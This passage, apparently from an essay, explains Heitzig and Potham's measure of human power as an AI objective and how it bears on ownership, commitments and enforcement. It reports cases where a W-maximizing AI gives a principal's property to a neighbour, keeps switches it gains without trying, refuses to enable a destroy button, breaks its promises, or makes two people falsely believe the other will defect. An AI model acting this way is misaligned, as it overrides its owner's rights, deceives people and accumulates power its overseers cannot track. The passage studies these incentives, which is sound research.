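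An AI that used the measure as its objective would need to know about such norms, because the total over several people takes no account of legal ownership. Heitzig and Potham want AI systems to avoid concentrating power, so their total gives the most weight to the people with the least power. In the simplest version, the AI tries to minimize the sum of 2^(−W) over everyone.

Suppose the principal has 4 bits of power in the rest of her life, her neighbour has 1 bit, and control of the workshop would add 2.32 bits to either. If the principal keeps it, the sum is 1/80 + 1/2, or 0.51. If the AI gives it to the neighbour, the sum is 1/16 + 1/10, or 0.16. The AI prefers the lower sum, so it would give the neighbour the principal's workshop, unless its model included the harm that people suffer when nobody can rely on keeping what they own. Some people may welcome that result, even though it disregards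 the principal's ownership.

### Commitments that shrink the AI's choices

Ownership could also enter the measure through public commitments. In the 2025 paper, the state includes a record of the AI's commitments, and each commitment rules out some of its actions. Since a person expects the AI to take the worst action still open to it, ruling out actions lets her plan better.

The paper gives the example of a robot that can do task A or task B for a person who wants one of them done. If the robot commits to doing A when she presses button 1 and B when she presses button 2, and she is fully rational, she gets whichever she wants and W is 1 bit. If the robot just does A, W is 0.

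If the robot secretly plans to obey the buttons but doesn't commit to it, she expects the worst from both and presses one at random. She then has a 1/2 chance of reaching each goal, and W is −1 bit. A secretly obedient robot therefore scores below one that ignores her. Heitzig and Potham admit that the worst-case assumption isn't realistic, but they chose it because it gives the AI a reason to commit.

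In the 2026 version, the person doesn't have to expect the worst. Heitzig and Potham prove that if a fully rational person thinks the AI might do anything it hasn't ruled out, then for an AI that maximizes her power, no strategy gives her more power than committing at the start to what it would have done anyway. This commitment usually gives her strictly more power than silence would, because she can plan around what the AI will do.

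In the workshop, the AI could commit to making whatever the principal orders and doing nothing else. Her W would then be 2.32 bits, and the AI's POWER would fall to 0.5 because it would no longer have a choice. People hope a deed will have the same effect.

### What makes a commitment binding

Both papers assume that an AI can't break its commitments, and neither explains what would stop it. An AI that signs a promise to follow orders still has its passwords, so a modeller who removes some of the AI's possible actions because of the signature is assuming an enforcement probability p of 1.

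Some commitments remove actions. For example, the AI could change the machines' access list so that they accept only the principal's commands, which removes the AI's option to command them if it can't change the list back. For other commitments, the modeller should leave the forbidden action in the model and include whatever might stop the AI from taking it.

Suppose the AI breaks its promise with probability b by making tables whatever the principal ordered. Enforcement stops it with probability p, and her order then goes ahead. If she wants tables, she gets them for certain. For any other outcome her chance is 1 − b(1 − p), which takes the place of q in the formula. With p = 0.5:

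| Chance that the AI tries to break its promise | AI's POWER | Principal's W |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 2.32 bits |
| 0.2 | 0.667 | 2.08 bits |
| 1 | 0.667 | 1.00 bit |

The AI's POWER is the same in every row because it doesn't depend on what the AI intends. An AI that deliberately made something other than what she ordered would do more damage. Every goal, including tables, would then have a 0.5 chance, and W would be 0.32 bits. An assessor without good evidence about the AI's intentions should report that figure alongside the optimistic one.

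### The locked-door experiment

The 2025 paper tests the measure in a gridworld, a small map of square cells, with one robot and one simulated human. The human's goal is to reach a green square behind a locked door that the human can't open. The robot has no information about the green square. It treats every open cell as a possible goal and learns by trial and error which actions raise the human's power over time.

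Heitzig and Potham trained the robot five times with different random seeds. Every time, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside so the human could pass. They had not rewarded it for any of these steps, which were useful because opening the door let the human reach more cells. If the number of cells she could reach for certain doubled, W would rise by one bit.

The experiment shows that a robot can learn helpful behaviour from this objective, at least on one small map. We can learn almost nothing about property from it, because the key and the door have no owner and nobody else on the map could object. If the room behind the door had belonged to a neighbour, the same objective would have taught the robot to help someone enter it without permission. A test of ownership would need at least a second person with a claim to the room, and a comparison between worlds where people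 do and don't respect that claim.

### When both gain power

The owner's power and the AI's can rise together. When the AI builds on the landowner's site, keeps the passwords and obeys the principal, its POWER rises from 0.5 to 0.833 while her W rises from 0 to 2.32 bits.

Heitzig and Potham describe a case where the AI gains more power than the human without trying to. A robot opens a series of boxes containing switches, and each switch controls a separate part of the world. Fewer than half of the switches in each box have labels the human can read. The robot gives her those and keeps the rest, because handing over switches she can't use would delay opening the next box.

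If each box held ten switches, four of them readable, the human would control 40 switches after ten boxes and the robot would control 60. W would record her gain of 40 bits but not the robot's 60 switches. In a variant where the robot must flip the leftover switches before the next box becomes available, the robot also uses its extra power.

In the 2026 version, Heitzig and Potham call it debatable whether this is a problem as long as human power rises too. It probably is a problem for a transfer of ownership, because an AI that keeps the unreadable switches may be able to take back what it gave away. W would reflect this only if the model predicted that the AI would take it back.

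An AI that maximizes its owner's power may also refuse her things that ownership normally includes, such as the ability to destroy what she owns. In one of the paper's examples, a human has 100 options with the robot's help and fewer without it, and the robot decides whether to let her use a pause button and a destroy button. If it expects a 1% chance per step that she will press each button, it never enables the destroy button, because destruction would permanently reduce her options. If the chance that she will press the destroy button is 0.1%, it enables that button only if she would still have at least about 92 options without the robot. It usually enables the pause button.

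The AI might also mislead people. In another example, two people do best overall if both cooperate, but each prefers to defect if she expects the other to cooperate. The robot can raise their combined power by making each believe, falsely, that the other will defect, so that both cooperate. These incentives arise only if an AI pursues the measure as a goal, so they aren't a reason to avoid using W to assess a transfer.

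### How much depends on the model of the human

The figure of 2.32 bits is for a fully rational principal. If β is instead 2, she gives the right one of five orders only 65% of the time, and her W is 1.07 bits even if every order takes effect. If the workshop had 20 possible outcomes, she would choose correctly 28% of the time and W would fall to 0.65 bits. At this β, W is highest with about six options. The estimate of the principal's competence can therefore affect W as much as the locks do.

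Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking", in which training produces a convenient but inaccurate model, particularly of how people behave. An AI that overestimates how well the principal understands the control panel will conclude that it has given her more power than she really has. The 2026 version takes the human model as an input, which leaves open who supplies that model and who checks it.

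Small modelling choices can also change the advice. Both papers calculate how many times a robot should request confirmation from someone who makes a mistake 10% of the time. With the same patience parameter, the answer is twice in the 2025 paper and once in the 2026 paper, because the later formula also discounts for the time taken by the final, successful round.

As with POWER, the result also depends on how finely the modeller divides the outcomes, a distortion that Heitzig and Potham acknowledge. If the modeller splits chairs into ten styles, a principal with full control gains 1.49 bits without getting a new machine. Counting the register entry as a goal could inflate her W in the same way. An assessor should therefore use the same five physical outcomes for her as for the AI, and estimate q from orders she has given.
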